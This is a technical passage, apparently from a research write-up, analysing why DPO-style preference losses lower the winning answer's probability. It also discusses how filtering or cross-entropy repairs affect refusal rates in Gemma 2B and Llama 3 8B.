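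With φ(x) = x, the constraint holds w + l, the probability that the model produces one of the two answers, at its reference value. In the single-draw reading of CPO, the loss is conditional on the model producing one of these answers, and ordinary CPO lets that condition become arbitrarily unlikely. The logical reading therefore identifies what ordinary CPO is missing here. For long answers, though, w + l is tiny to begin with, so holding it fixed does little to constrain the rest of the model's output.

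*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty for leaving the reference model instead. DPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which gives its loss the logarithms. Other f-divergences replace the logarithms with other functions, which can make the loss rise when the winner and loser both become less likely. For example, the chi-squared divergence, which is simple and convex, replaces log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀) with w/w₀ − l/l₀. If the winner is at half its reference probability and the loser at a tenth, the difference is 0.4. Shrinking both another tenfold cuts it to 0.04, so the loss rises, whereas DPO's difference of logarithms stays at 1.61. The new difference is not the logarithm of a ratio of products, so the translation into a truth table doesn't apply.

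### Removing pairs instead of changing the loss

Razin and colleagues tested a loss repair and a data repair on the refusal task where DPO had made Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse less. The loss repair added a cross-entropy term on the winner, with the weight λ that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts (1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama). The data repair kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, the pairs whose two answers have the least similar hidden embeddings.

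They divided the scores by length first, because the plain score favours pairs with long winners. In one of the lowest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs for Llama, the winner is a 508-token crab bisque recipe, and the loser is 16 tokens long and contains no recipe.

For comparison, they also trained on "gold" pairs, in which other models had written both answers. People had labelled one answer in each pair as a refusal and the other as compliant, and the refusal was always the winner. The table shows the average change in the winner's log probability over the training set.

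| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with cross-entropy | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with cross-entropy |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Cross-entropy raised the winners' probabilities, as its equation predicts. Filtering produced more refusals even though the winners' probabilities still fell by a factor of at least e²⁷. The pattern was the same with IPO, where filtering lowered the winners' log probabilities by 45.9 for Gemma and 29.2 for Llama, and cross-entropy raised them by 10.1 and 20.3.

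The content of the pairs explains this better than the loss does. In one training pair, the prompt asks for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and both answers are polite one-line refusals with the same closing question. DPO has to lower the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and after training Llama wrote the email. Pairs like this tend to have high CHES scores, so filtering mostly removes them. Mixed pairs, in which a refusal is preferred to a compliant answer, tend to remain. The preferred refusal may still lose probability, but that probability can go to other refusals, in which case the displacement is benign.

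Cross-entropy can also do harm here that filtering avoids. In some pairs both answers comply with the unsafe request and the winner is only better written, so imitating it trains the model to comply. Razin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it follows from how they built the pairs.

Some of the protection in the filtered runs may come from training less. The training set has about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18, and one pass in batches of 32 takes one update instead of about twelve. But less training alone would leave the refusal rate near its starting point, and filtering raised it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusals drop again. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have been a good control, but Razin and colleagues don't report one. They also don't specify whether the filtered log probabilities average over all the training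 pairs or only those they kept.

The gold pairs avoid the problem of size. With these pairs, the winners' probabilities rose instead of falling, even though DPO's formula, penalty and β were unchanged. But the learning rate was also lower, and winners written by other models probably started with more room to rise, so the size of the difference isn't a fair measure of the pairs' effect.

These results show a limit on what the semantics of a loss can explain. How the loss treats a joint fall helps to predict whether the winner's probability drops, as DPO-Shift shows, but not whether the model becomes less safe. W and L carry no information about what the answers contain, so "the winner is valid" is the same proposition whether the winner refuses or complies.

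### Remedies borrowed from classifiers

Two remedies for vacuous satisfaction worked in the classifier experiments. One gives less weight to examples with a low loss, and the other uses dual variables to shift weight between the two ways of satisfying a rule. None of the repairs above uses either remedy, so the classifier results are not yet evidence about preference tuning.

Reweighting by loss wouldn't transfer directly to DPO. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so a threshold on the loss could not have picked out the 18 pairs that CHES did. The loss doesn't reveal a joint collapse later in training either, so a useful weight would have to depend on w itself. The maximum in DPOP comes closest to this, since it acts only on pairs whose winner has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Yang and colleagues suggest another weight for future work, choosing f for each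 pair according to the sign of g_w · g_l.

Dual variables would fit the constrained losses more naturally. DPOP's α is fixed in advance, and DPO-Shift's f is either fixed or follows a preset schedule. A trained multiplier could grow while the winner's probability was below its value under the reference model and shrink once it recovered. On the refusal data, it would still have the same problem as cross-entropy, because when both answers in a pair are compliant, it would keep the probability of a compliant answer from falling.
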